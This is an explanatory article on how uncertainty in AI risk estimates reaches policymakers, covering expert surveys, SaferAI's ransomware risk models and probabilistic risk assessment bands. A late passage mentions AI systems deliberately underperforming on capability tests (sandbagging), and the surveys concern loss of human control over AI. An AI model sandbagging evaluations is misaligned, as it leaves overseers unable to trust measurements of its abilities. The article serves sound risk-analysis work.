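# How Uncertainty in AI Risk Estimates Is Communicated to Policymakers

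## What a risk estimate and its range say

An AI risk estimate is a statement, usually numerical, of how likely a harm from artificial intelligence is or how large it would be. The harms run from biased hiring software to human extinction. Governments use these estimates when deciding what to regulate, fund and prepare for. A single value, such as "5%", is a point estimate. A pair of lower and upper values is a range, a word people use for several quite different things.

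### Who produces estimates, and who receives them

Some estimates come from surveys of AI researchers. Others come from forecasting panels, which often include "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites one study in which the median superforecaster put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.0038, or 0.38%. (The "p(doom)" of his title is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.)

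Risk modellers break a harm into steps, estimate each step and combine the results. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI helps an attacker, and a computer simulation turned such estimates into a spread of possible outcomes. Evaluators test actual systems. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) re-analysed data on how a language model ranked the résumés of equally qualified white and Black men. AI developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that safety cases generally make a yes-or-no claim, which leaves decision-makers unsure how confident to be in it, and proposes attaching a probability.

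Much of this work relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls it crucial for new AI capabilities, misuse and alignment failures, because no historical data exist for them.

Risk estimates go to ministries, legislators, regulators and the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. These recipients use the estimates for different purposes. A regulator may have to rule on one product, while a finance ministry has to rank AI against pandemics and floods. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the forecasts but acknowledges that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority for society.

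### The parts of a complete estimate

Take the sentence "there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe". Most of what a minister would need is missing from it.

To interpret a risk estimate, a reader needs to know what event it covers and over what period. Lohn notes that the usual questions don't specify how much destruction counts as catastrophic, so one respondent may have a thousand deaths in mind and another human extinction. The period matters because the same total risk can imply very different yearly risks. If the yearly risk stays constant from 2026, a 5% risk by 2030 means about 1.3% a year, while a 5% risk by 2100 means about 0.07% a year.

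A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only if a stated assumption comes true. Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance if AI progress is rapid and a 1% chance otherwise, and thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. Her overall estimate is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1%, or 5.75%. Reporting the 20% without its condition would more than triple that estimate.

The central value needs a label too, since a median, an average and a "most likely" value can differ widely for the same set of answers. The range should appear next to it, with a note on what kind of range it is. Two hiring tools with the same average score can carry quite different risks if their scores vary by different amounts. Wilson and colleagues show this with a fairness score on which anything below 0.8 counts as harmful. When they hold the expected score at 0.85 and widen the variation around it, the probability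 of a harmful result rises by more than 60%.

The last element is the basis for the estimate, which may be records of past events, a model, tests of a system, or opinion. Risk analysts sometimes grade the knowledge behind an estimate as strong, moderate or weak, a practice that Wilson and colleagues recommend. Sound methods still yield weak knowledge when data are scarce, so a weak grade doesn't imply that the analyst did poor work.

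Published research often gives only a central value. Wilson and colleagues looked at 28 reports of results from academic studies of bias in hiring tools and found that 21 gave only point estimates. Bias in hiring tools is just one part of the field, and data on it are plentiful.

### Four things that all go by the name of range

- A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. In the résumé data, Wilson and colleagues found discriminatory outcomes in 55.4% of screening scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.1% to 56.7%.
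- A credible interval is a range that a person or model holds, with a stated probability, to contain the true value. A forecaster might be 90% sure that AI-assisted fraud will cost her country between $2 billion and $60 billion in 2030.
- Expert spread is how far the answers of different experts lie apart. Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference.
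- A set of scenarios marks out possible futures, often without saying how likely each one is. A planner might assume fraud losses of $5 billion if AI progress stalls and $40 billion if it speeds up.

All four can look the same on the page, as two numbers with a dash between them. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), a multidisciplinary review by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, ranks nine ways of expressing uncertainty by precision, from a full probability distribution to a denial that any uncertainty exists. The confidence interval comes second and the bare range third, because a bare range gives no information about the underlying distribution. One of the review's examples is India's 2014 tiger survey, which reported between 1,945 and 2,491 tigers. From those two figures alone, a reader cannot tell whether 2,600 tigers would be mildly surprising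 or almost impossible.

The most tempting mistake with AI risk estimates is to read the spread among experts' estimates as a credible interval. Here are five invented expert estimates of the cost of AI-assisted fraud in 2030, in billions of dollars.

| Expert | Central value | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 to 60 |
| B | 10 | 2 to 70 |
| C | 10 | 1 to 55 |
| D | 11 | 2 to 80 |
| E | 12 | 2 to 60 |

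The 25th and 75th percentiles of the central values are $10 billion and $11 billion, so "Experts expect losses of $10–11 billion" correctly reports the spread among the experts. But it would badly mislead a treasury, because none of the five would be astonished by losses of $3 billion or $50 billion. Their agreement may also be weak evidence about fraud. Perhaps all five read the same industry report, or saw one another's answers and moved their own closer together.

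Experts can also disagree widely while each feels certain. One might estimate 2 and be sure the answer lies between 1 and 3, while another estimates 60 and is sure it lies between 50 and 70. At least one of them is wrong, and the average of their estimates would match neither expert's view.

### Chance, ignorance and the quality of the evidence

Analysts separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process, such as the roll of a known die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Lohn illustrates both with a die of which an observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The observer could remove the epistemic uncertainty by turning the die over to see the other three faces, but still wouldn't know how it will land.

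Most real risks mix the two. Lohn's view is that the mixture differs by subject: cyber intrusions are common enough to yield statistics, whereas ignorance dominates in existential risk from AI, which has no run of past events to learn from. (He would have analysts report two further quantities, Belief and Plausibility, which track the evidence for and against a claim.)

A confidence interval mostly captures uncertainty due to chance, and the résumé data show how much it can leave out. The 55.4% figure depends on a rule of thumb from American employment practice, which counts a selection process as discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. When Wilson and colleagues used another common threshold, which is based on statistical significance and sets the line at two-thirds, the share of discriminatory outcomes fell to 20.7% (95% confidence interval 19.7% to 21.8%).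 Both estimates have narrow intervals, but they differ by about 35 percentage points.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that an assessor could report the full range, from 19.67% to 56.70%. That is a fairer picture, though the range is no longer a 95% confidence interval. It is debatable whether research alone could narrow it, because someone must also decide what should count as discrimination.

Van der Bles and colleagues also distinguish two levels of uncertainty, direct and indirect. Direct uncertainty is about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and a communicator can express it as a probability or an interval. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the underlying knowledge, and communicators usually express it as a list of caveats or a grade. In a courtroom, the chance that a stranger's DNA would match the sample is an example of direct uncertainty, while doubt about whether the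 laboratory contaminated the sample is indirect.

Their examples include two surveys of violent deaths in the Iraq war. One estimated 601,027 deaths up to June 2006, with a 95% confidence interval of 426,369 to 793,663. The other estimated 151,000, with a 95% range of 104,000 to 223,000. The two ranges do not overlap. Each range expresses direct uncertainty, given that survey's methods. A reader who saw only the first survey could not have told from its interval that another team might estimate a quarter as many deaths. For that, the reader also needed to know how far to trust the survey's methods.

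An AI risk estimate of "5%, with an expert spread of 2% to 10%" gives direct information about where the experts' answers lie. "Most of those invited did not reply, and those who did may be unusually worried" gives indirect information. Widening the range would not convey this, because the reader could not tell why it was wider.

### What a range around a one-off probability can mean

Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, American intelligence officers disagreed about whether he was in the compound they were watching. In Barack Obama's later account, which van der Bles and colleagues quote, some put the chance at 30% or 40% and others as high as 80% or 90%. Obama told them, "this is basically 50–50". Bin Laden was either there or not, so there was no correct percentage for the officers to find.

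Every p(doom) estimate is also a subjective probability. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that such a probability measures how strongly someone believes a claim given the evidence, rather than a frequency in the world. The essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that a personal p(doom) of 15% differs in structure from the probability of a bridge collapse. A bridge engineer can look at how other bridges have fared.

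When a forecaster gives a risk of "5%, with a range of 1% to 9%", it is unclear what the range means. It cannot be a confidence interval, because nobody can repeat the century to see how the estimate would vary, and it is not obvious that there is a true value for a credible interval to contain. A sceptic can go further and argue that the range is unnecessary. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to two pictures of how AI works, one in which the chance of catastrophe is 1% and one in which it is 9%. Her probability is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5%, and that is the only figure she would use for a single bet on the event.

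A comparison of two coins answers the sceptic. An observer knows that the first coin is fair but has no evidence about which way the second is biased, so both get 50% for heads on the next toss. If each coin is then tossed once and lands heads, the estimate for the fair coin stays at 50%, while the estimate for the other rises, to 67% if the observer had thought every possible bias equally likely. Philosophers call the first estimate resilient. Resilience can also come from experience. If a coin whose bias was equally unknown at the start has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, one more head shifts the estimate only from 50% to about 50.5%.

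On this reading, the forecaster's 1% to 9% describes how far her estimate would move if she learned which picture of AI was right. The range is useful to a government even though it would not change a bet placed today. If next year's research could move the figure from 5% to 1% or 9%, there is a case for paying for the research, and perhaps for preferring measures that are easy to tighten or undo. If the 5% is resilient, there is little benefit in waiting for more evidence. The forecaster should also say what would change her estimate, because a range without that information is hard to act on.

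A more radical reading replaces the single number with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out the view that evidence sometimes warrants such a set. The fair coin then gets exactly 50%, and the mystery coin gets everything from 0 to 100%. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, says that the probabilities in such a set often draw together as evidence comes in. In an AI example from Wilson and colleagues, an assessor might say that a model has between a 25% and a 50% chance of producing inaccurate information. This means she thinks the error is at least as likely as two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and at most as likely as heads on a single toss.

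Defenders of single probabilities reply that resilience already captures the difference between the coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this, but objects that resilience cannot justify the common and seemingly reasonable preference for betting on the fair coin. Sets of probabilities have a different weakness, which is that a wide set can reflect either thin evidence or conflicting evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about a coin's bias, for example, the set is wide even though there is plenty of evidence. A policymaker who sees "1% to 25%" cannot tell which of the two the range reflects without asking.

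The coins also make the problem look easier than it is, because a coin has two sides and, without other evidence, 50% is a natural first guess. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls objects from a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No similar symmetry suggests a first guess at how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe looks more like the bag than the coin, so two careful people with the same evidence can start with very different estimates, and each can in good faith give a range that excludes the other's estimate.

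## How a risk model produces a range

People who disagree about the overall chance of a disaster can break it into steps and find the step on which they disagree. Engineers have long assessed nuclear power stations in this way, and in December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a version for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and its companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies it to cybercrime. The result is a distribution for the expected damage per year, from which a reader can take a median, a mean or a range.

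### From a scenario to a distribution

The method starts from a scenario, which specifies a kind of attacker, target and line of attack. In one scenario, a gang of about ten professional criminals breaks into a small company through a flaw in its website, copies and encrypts its files, and demands a ransom. The modellers split the risk into four factors: the number of such gangs, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year.

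The modellers split the chance of success further, into stages such as getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights and spreading through the network. They assume that the attacker must complete every stage. Experts estimate the chance of completing each stage if the previous one succeeded, and the modellers multiply the estimates. If four stages each have an 80% chance of success, the overall chance is 41%. Finer splitting makes each question easier to answer, but Murray and colleagues point out that experts who judge only the listed routes through a stage cannot allow for unlisted ones, as they could if they judged the stage as a whole.

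The modellers first estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They draw on incident reports, law-enforcement figures and data from security firms, and an expert reviews the estimates. To test this review, the team sent one cybersecurity expert a model with twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified. He objected to all three, though mildly in two cases. For example, when the team replaced a best guess of 50% with 85%, he called the figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and the team had warned him that some probabilities might be false.

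The modellers next add the effect of AI. Nobody has data on how much a given AI system helps a ransomware gang, so they use results from two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, as an indicator. Cybench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities. The modellers rank the tasks by difficulty. For a given task, they ask the experts to suppose that the gang has full use of an AI system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and to estimate the chance that the gang completes this stage of the attack. The experts do this for about five tasks, which gives the modellers a curve relating test performance to risk. The modellers can then place a new AI system on the curve without consulting the experts again.

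The questioning follows the IDEA protocol, whose initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the material and answer alone, meet to discuss their differences, and then answer again in private. They do not have to agree, and the analysts combine the second set of answers. For each quantity, an expert gives four numbers:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
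3. a best guess
4. the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to curb overconfidence. The process is slow because the ransomware model has ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert gives up to 50 sets of answers per round, all with written reasons. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted.

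Analysts then turn each set of four numbers into a curve. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that a gang attempts between 10 and 60 attacks a year, and her best guess is 20. The analyst looks for a curve that peaks at 20 and has 90% of its area between 10 and 60. For quantities like this, the modellers use the PERT distribution, which has a firm lower limit *a*, a firm upper limit *b*, a peak *m*, and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. Limits of about 5 and 100 fit this expert's answers, so the mean is (5 + 80 + 100)/6, or about 31. This is about 50% higher than her best guess because her range extends further above the guess than below it. For probabilities, the modellers use a related curve, the beta distribution, which only covers values between 0 and 100%.

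The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses repeated random draws instead of difficult algebra. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the product. It repeats this many times, and the middle 90% of the products is the 90% range. Each draw uses one expert for all the factors because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing experts within a draw would remove that pattern.

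The range combines the spread between experts' estimates with each expert's own uncertainty. For the five invented fraud forecasters in the previous section, the 90% range would run from under $2 billion to over $60 billion.

### Three uncertain numbers multiplied

A smaller invented model, with three factors, shows what the simulation does to a range.

| Factor | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
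| Attempted attacks per year | 100 | 32 to 316 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 0.32% to 3.2% |
| Loss per success | $10m | $3.2m to $32m |

Each range is lognormal, so the true value is as likely to be three times the median as a third of it. All three ranges run from the median divided by 3.16 to the median multiplied by 3.16. The median of the product is 100 × 1% × $10m, or $10m a year.

Multiplying the three lower ends and then the three upper ends gives a range of $0.3m to $316m for the product, but this assumes that the worst case for every factor occurs at once. If the factors are independent, the chance that all three exceed their upper ends is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Usually a high value for one factor is combined with a middling or low value for another. For independent lognormal factors, the width of the product's range on a log scale is the square root of the sum of the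 squares of the factors' widths, so three equal uncertainties make it √3 times as wide as one factor's range, rather than 3 times. Since 3.16 to the power √3 is about 7.3, the 90% range runs from $10m divided by 7.3 to $10m multiplied by 7.3, or about $1.4m to $73m.

| Assumption | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factors are independent | $10m | $21m | $1.4m to $73m |
| The factors rise and fall together perfectly | $10m | $91m | $0.3m to $316m |

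Multiplying the ends is therefore right only in the second row. Real factors often fall somewhere between the rows. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if its chance of success rose, and that their model does not measure this link. Leaving out such a link makes the range too narrow and the mean too low. The low mean is easier to overlook because the median does not change.

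Even with the dependence settled, "the estimate" could mean the median, the mean or the most likely value. In the first row, the median is $10m, so the expected annual loss is as likely to be above that as below it. The mean is $21m because a few very large values pull it up, and there is only about a 27% chance that the expected annual loss exceeds it. The most likely value, at the peak of the curve, is about $2.3m. Officials who each quote a different one of these figures accurately could therefore be almost a factor of ten apart. A government weighing the cost of a defence against the losses it would prevent should normally use the mean, but survey reports more often give the median, and experts tend to give the most likely value when asked for a best guess.

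The range covers only uncertainty about the average annual loss, not the variation in losses from year to year due to chance. Suppose researchers knew for certain that attackers make 100 attempts a year, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and that each success costs $10m. The range would shrink to a single point, $10m. Yet about 37% of years would pass without any loss, and about 8% would bring losses of $30m or more.

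The simulation covers epistemic but not aleatory uncertainty. Murray and colleagues note that a second layer of simulation could add aleatory uncertainty, but they omit it for simplicity. Their abstract gives "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as an example of a claim the method allows. Most readers would take this to be about the damage in an actual year, which also depends on the aleatory uncertainty that the simulation leaves out.

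### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine scenarios, from an amateur who doctors invoices to a state that steals missile designs, and estimates the risk of each at three levels of AI capability. The first is the baseline without useful AI. The second is the state of the art in October 2025, when the best systems had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks attempted and 12.5% of BountyBench. The third is saturation, where an AI system can solve essentially everything in both benchmarks. The BountyBench result came from a model that was already dated, so the second level probably understates what attackers could use at the time.

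The nine human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on small companies. For the other eight, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with invented professional profiles, such as a specialist in staging mock attacks.

The team used the human answers to test whether experts know when to be unsure. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason for doubt and, on one view of rational disagreement, should give a wider interval. For each expert, the team measured the correlation between the width of the intervals and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. The correlation averaged 0.38, but ranged from 0.08, meaning almost no relationship, to 0.8, a strong one.

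A low score doesn't prove overconfidence. The test assumes that everyone has the same information, but an expert who has spent years negotiating with ransomware gangs may be right to disagree with the others and be confident. The team measured width as the highest value minus the lowest, so an interval that an expert held with 60% confidence counts the same as an equally wide one held with 95%. All nine could also be far from the truth, as the team acknowledges.

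Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimates for every task, from the easiest to the hardest, as though greater AI capability made no difference. These answers affect the fitted curves and therefore the final range, where a reader cannot distinguish them from an expert's considered uncertainty.

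On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of a loss, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. The human estimate of AI's effect on total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

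Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. But the simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because their profiles were too similar. They sometimes judged that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less. Eight of the nine ranges come entirely from simulated experts' answers, so they may well be too narrow.

A narrow interval can change the direction of a result. State-of-the-art AI raised the risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios but appeared to lower it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts expected the AI tools of the time to mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The rest was an artefact of how the simulated experts replaced the baseline intervals, which often had a long tail on one side, with narrower, more symmetrical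 ones.

Under the PERT formula, lowering an expert's upper limit lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. The earlier expert, with a best guess of 20 and limits of 5 and 100, had a mean of 31. If the upper limit were 35 instead, the mean would be 20, about a third lower.

### Why the range widens as AI improves

In almost every scenario, the distribution of total risk widened as capability rose. Some of this widening is arithmetic, because if expected losses grow fivefold and the relative uncertainty stays the same, the range in dollars also becomes five times as wide. But in the human estimates, extreme outcomes became more prominent at each higher level of capability even after the team rescaled the distributions to remove differences in size. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern and were least uncertain for the state of the art.

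The human experts had good reason to become less sure, because incident records support the baseline, while the saturated level describes AI systems that nobody had yet observed. They had to guess what a test score would mean for real crime, and their workshop notes show how hard that was. Some thought AI would bring new gangs into the market. Others replied that technical skill was not the main barrier, since one ransomware group had required a deposit of one bitcoin from would-be partners. The experts also disagreed sharply over ransom payments, because it was unclear whether an AI system that excels at hacking could also negotiate well.

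Experts' estimates of quantities diverged more as the benchmark task got harder, but their estimates of probabilities did not. The study suggests this is because a probability cannot exceed 100%, whereas the number of attacks and the size of a loss have no upper limit. The stable spread among the probability estimates is therefore weak evidence that experts better understood the stages those estimates describe.

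The error bars in the study's charts cover only the middle 50% of each distribution, so the true value would fall outside them half the time even if the model were perfect. In the ransomware model, the mean of the human estimates lay above the top of the bar. The worked example is slightly less lopsided, and its middle 50%, from $4.4m to $23m, just includes the mean of $21m.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers and recommends using the results for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. The results may not support even relative comparisons for the two scenarios in which the intervals helped to turn an increase into a decrease. The stronger reason to publish the numbers is that another expert can now look up the figure for a particular stage of a particular attack and say that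 it is wrong.

### Bands instead of distributions

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same engineering tradition but expresses risks as ranges. Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods for working out how a complex system could fail, how likely each failure is and how bad it would be. In a nuclear power station, analysts can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves. An AI system has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with new training or new tools. Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that a precise probability would imply too much certainty, so their assessors place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, typically an order of magnitude wide, such as 1% to 10%.

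Assessors also write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and record the uncertainty at every step from a feature of the AI system to a harm in society. This record matters because a safety assessment can fail when one of its assumptions is wrong, and nobody will notice if the assumption was never written down. A workbook then combines the assessors' judgements into a report card. The framework's creators care more about asking the right questions than about the quality of each answer, so they ask assessors to work through a wide taxonomy of capabilities, knowledge, access and areas of impact.

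Bands and distributions lose different information. Suppose an assessor had to put the worked example into a band of either $1m to $10m or $10m to $100m. The median is exactly $10m, with about 47% of the probability in each band, so the choice would be nearly arbitrary. A minister would see only the chosen band, and not that the other was about equally likely. Bands also have fixed widths, so they do not widen when the assessor knows less. A reader has to learn how uncertain the assessor is from the notes, which may not accompany the report card.

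An advantage of bands is that no one will mistake "between 1% and 10%" for a measurement. The SaferAI method can report "$1.4m to $73m", and the two significant figures suggest more precision than estimates from nine volunteers and a language model can support. A distribution is still better for finding which factor contributes most to the uncertainty, or for testing what happens when a factor changes. But assessors who need to cover hundreds of poorly understood hazards could not realistically elicit a distribution for each.

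### What no range of this kind contains

A Monte Carlo range shows how a model's output varies as its inputs vary. Running ten million draws instead of ten thousand makes the ends of the range more stable, but no number of draws will include a scenario the modellers left out.

A risk model has to leave some scenarios out. Murray and colleagues calculate that their example categories of attacker, target and method could combine in 560 ways, and the cyber study models nine. The selection favours attacks that have happened before, which they defend for a one-year horizon. This makes the study less likely to include the novel threats that worry many people most, such as an AI agent that spreads a new kind of computer worm. Some of these threats also cannot be estimated by multiplying a baseline. If amateur hackers never attack uranium-processing plants today, the baseline is zero, and any multiple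 of it is still zero even once AI makes such attacks feasible. Wisakanto and colleagues use their taxonomy to search more widely, but they accept that no one can list every way AI could cause harm, and recommend an ample margin for risks that nobody has thought of.

Each scenario also has gaps. Risk models often include a "leak" term, a small allowance for routes to the same outcome that the modellers have not listed, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. In the worked example, suppose that 1% of attempts succeed by the route in the model and another 1% by a route nobody considered. The true expected loss would be about twice the estimate, but the published range would not change.

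Errors in a model's structure can also push the estimate up. The cyber models assume that attackers can get round whatever safeguards an AI developer has installed, and they leave out improvements in defences. Because some omissions make the estimate too low and others too high, a reader cannot correct for them by raising the top of the range.

The most worrying structural error would affect every scenario at once, because all the models take benchmark results as an accurate measure of what an AI system can do. Testers may fail to draw out a system's full abilities, and a system might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they added it to their models. They have not yet added it, so the published ranges are as narrow as they would be if every test were reliable.

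## How survey answers become one headline figure

A survey asks people directly for the final probability, rather than calculating it from many smaller estimates as a risk model does. This is quicker and lets thousands of people answer, but someone then has to combine their answers into a single figure.

The best-known surveys of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group wrote to researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. It received 2,778 replies, from 15% of the working addresses.

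### Median, mean and share above a cutoff

One question was how likely future progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

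The same survey answers can produce very different headline figures. In an invented example, ten researchers put the risk at 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median is 5%, the mean is 16.4%, and four of the ten gave at least 10%. A journalist could accurately write that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk, that researchers put the risk at 16% on average, or that 40% of researchers see a risk of 10% or more.

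The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If the person who said 70% had said 99%, the median would still be 5%, while the mean would rise to 19.3%. Someone who thought each respondent equally likely to be right would hold the mean as their own probability, but a few people's answers can dominate it. In the invented example, the top two answers make up almost three-quarters of the sum of all the answers.

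A share above a cutoff shows how widespread a level of concern is, but it depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the same ten answers, 60% were at least 5%, and 20% were at least 50%. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the 103 researchers in a Cybernews poll put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. That figure doesn't show whether the others said 9% or zero.

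Even the difference between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" matters, because people tend to answer in round numbers. DailyAI reported that across four questions in the 2023 survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the survey team as saying that up to 51.4% gave a chance "greater than" 10%. That cannot be literally right, because if more than half the respondents to a question had answered above 10%, its median would have been above 10%, and the highest median was exactly 10%. The same article calls the 5% median a mean, but the actual mean was more than three times as high.

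Forecasting groups often combine answers with a geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them and so gives very low answers more influence. Six forecasters at Samotsvety (2024) gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40% for AI in a list of possible precursors of existential catastrophe. The median of these is 13% and the mean is 17.3%, but Samotsvety used a geometric mean and published 9.7%. This figure matches a geometric mean of the odds, while the geometric mean of the probabilities is 8.7%. Samotsvety published all six answers with the result, so readers can apply a different rule.

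### What the headlines kept of the question

On 4 January 2024, AI Impacts announced the result in a post that gave a median of 5% or more for "human extinction or similar". TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's leader, also refers to extinction "or similarly severe outcomes". The Washington Examiner's headline, *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024), mentions only extinction.

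The missing words cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. AI Impacts included these futures to count every outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's methods, that the share may be low, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. She accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

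The Examiner's article also adds a condition, that AI first becomes more intelligent than humans. A separate question in the survey had a similar condition. Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then judge how good or bad the long-run effect would be. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was also 5%, but extinction was only an example of such an outcome, so the headline doesn't match either question.

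### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the response rate was 10% and the analysis covers 1,580 people. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, which had the same wording as in 2023, the median rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

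The headline "Researchers' estimate of catastrophe doubles" would correctly report the median, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. Much of the difference again comes from people answering in round numbers. If the two people who said 5% in the invented example had said 10%, the median would have doubled to 10%, while the mean would have risen only from 16.4% to 17.4%. A median that lies between two common answers can jump when only a modest share of people change their minds.

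When AI Impacts pooled answers to the three wordings of the extinction question in the 2024 survey, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. These three numbers take up hardly more space than the median, and a minister can see from them that a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. Most respondents agreed that the risk was not negligible, so Hanania's conclusion that "the field can't agree on anything" goes a little far. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends that charts of when advanced AI will arrive show the middle 50% of individual answers, and the case for doing the same with risk is at least as strong.

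Comparisons with earlier surveys need more care because the questions can differ. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, found a median of 2% for "extremely bad" effects of machines that outperform people at everything. The 10% figure for 2024 comes from a different question, about extinction or disempowerment. Plotting 2% for 2019, 5% for 2023 and 10% for 2024 would therefore misleadingly suggest that concern had risen fivefold in five years. On the "extremely bad" question, AI Impacts found a median of 5% in both 2016 and 2023.

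The 2024 answers were also well over a year old before anyone could quote them. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts gave different respondents different wordings at random, which makes it possible to measure the effect. These are the 2023 results.

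| What respondents judged | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of machines that outperform people at everything is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

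Loss of control is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave higher figures. At least 655 people answered each version, so chance is an unlikely explanation. More plausibly, naming a cause helps people picture the outcome.

The low mean in the last row is probably due partly to the answer format. Respondents to that question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, whereas the extinction questions asked for a single number. Having to assign probabilities to four other outcomes makes it harder to give a figure as high as 70% for disaster. Without this effect, one might expect the last row to have the highest mean, because its question assumes very powerful AI and covers bad outcomes other than extinction.

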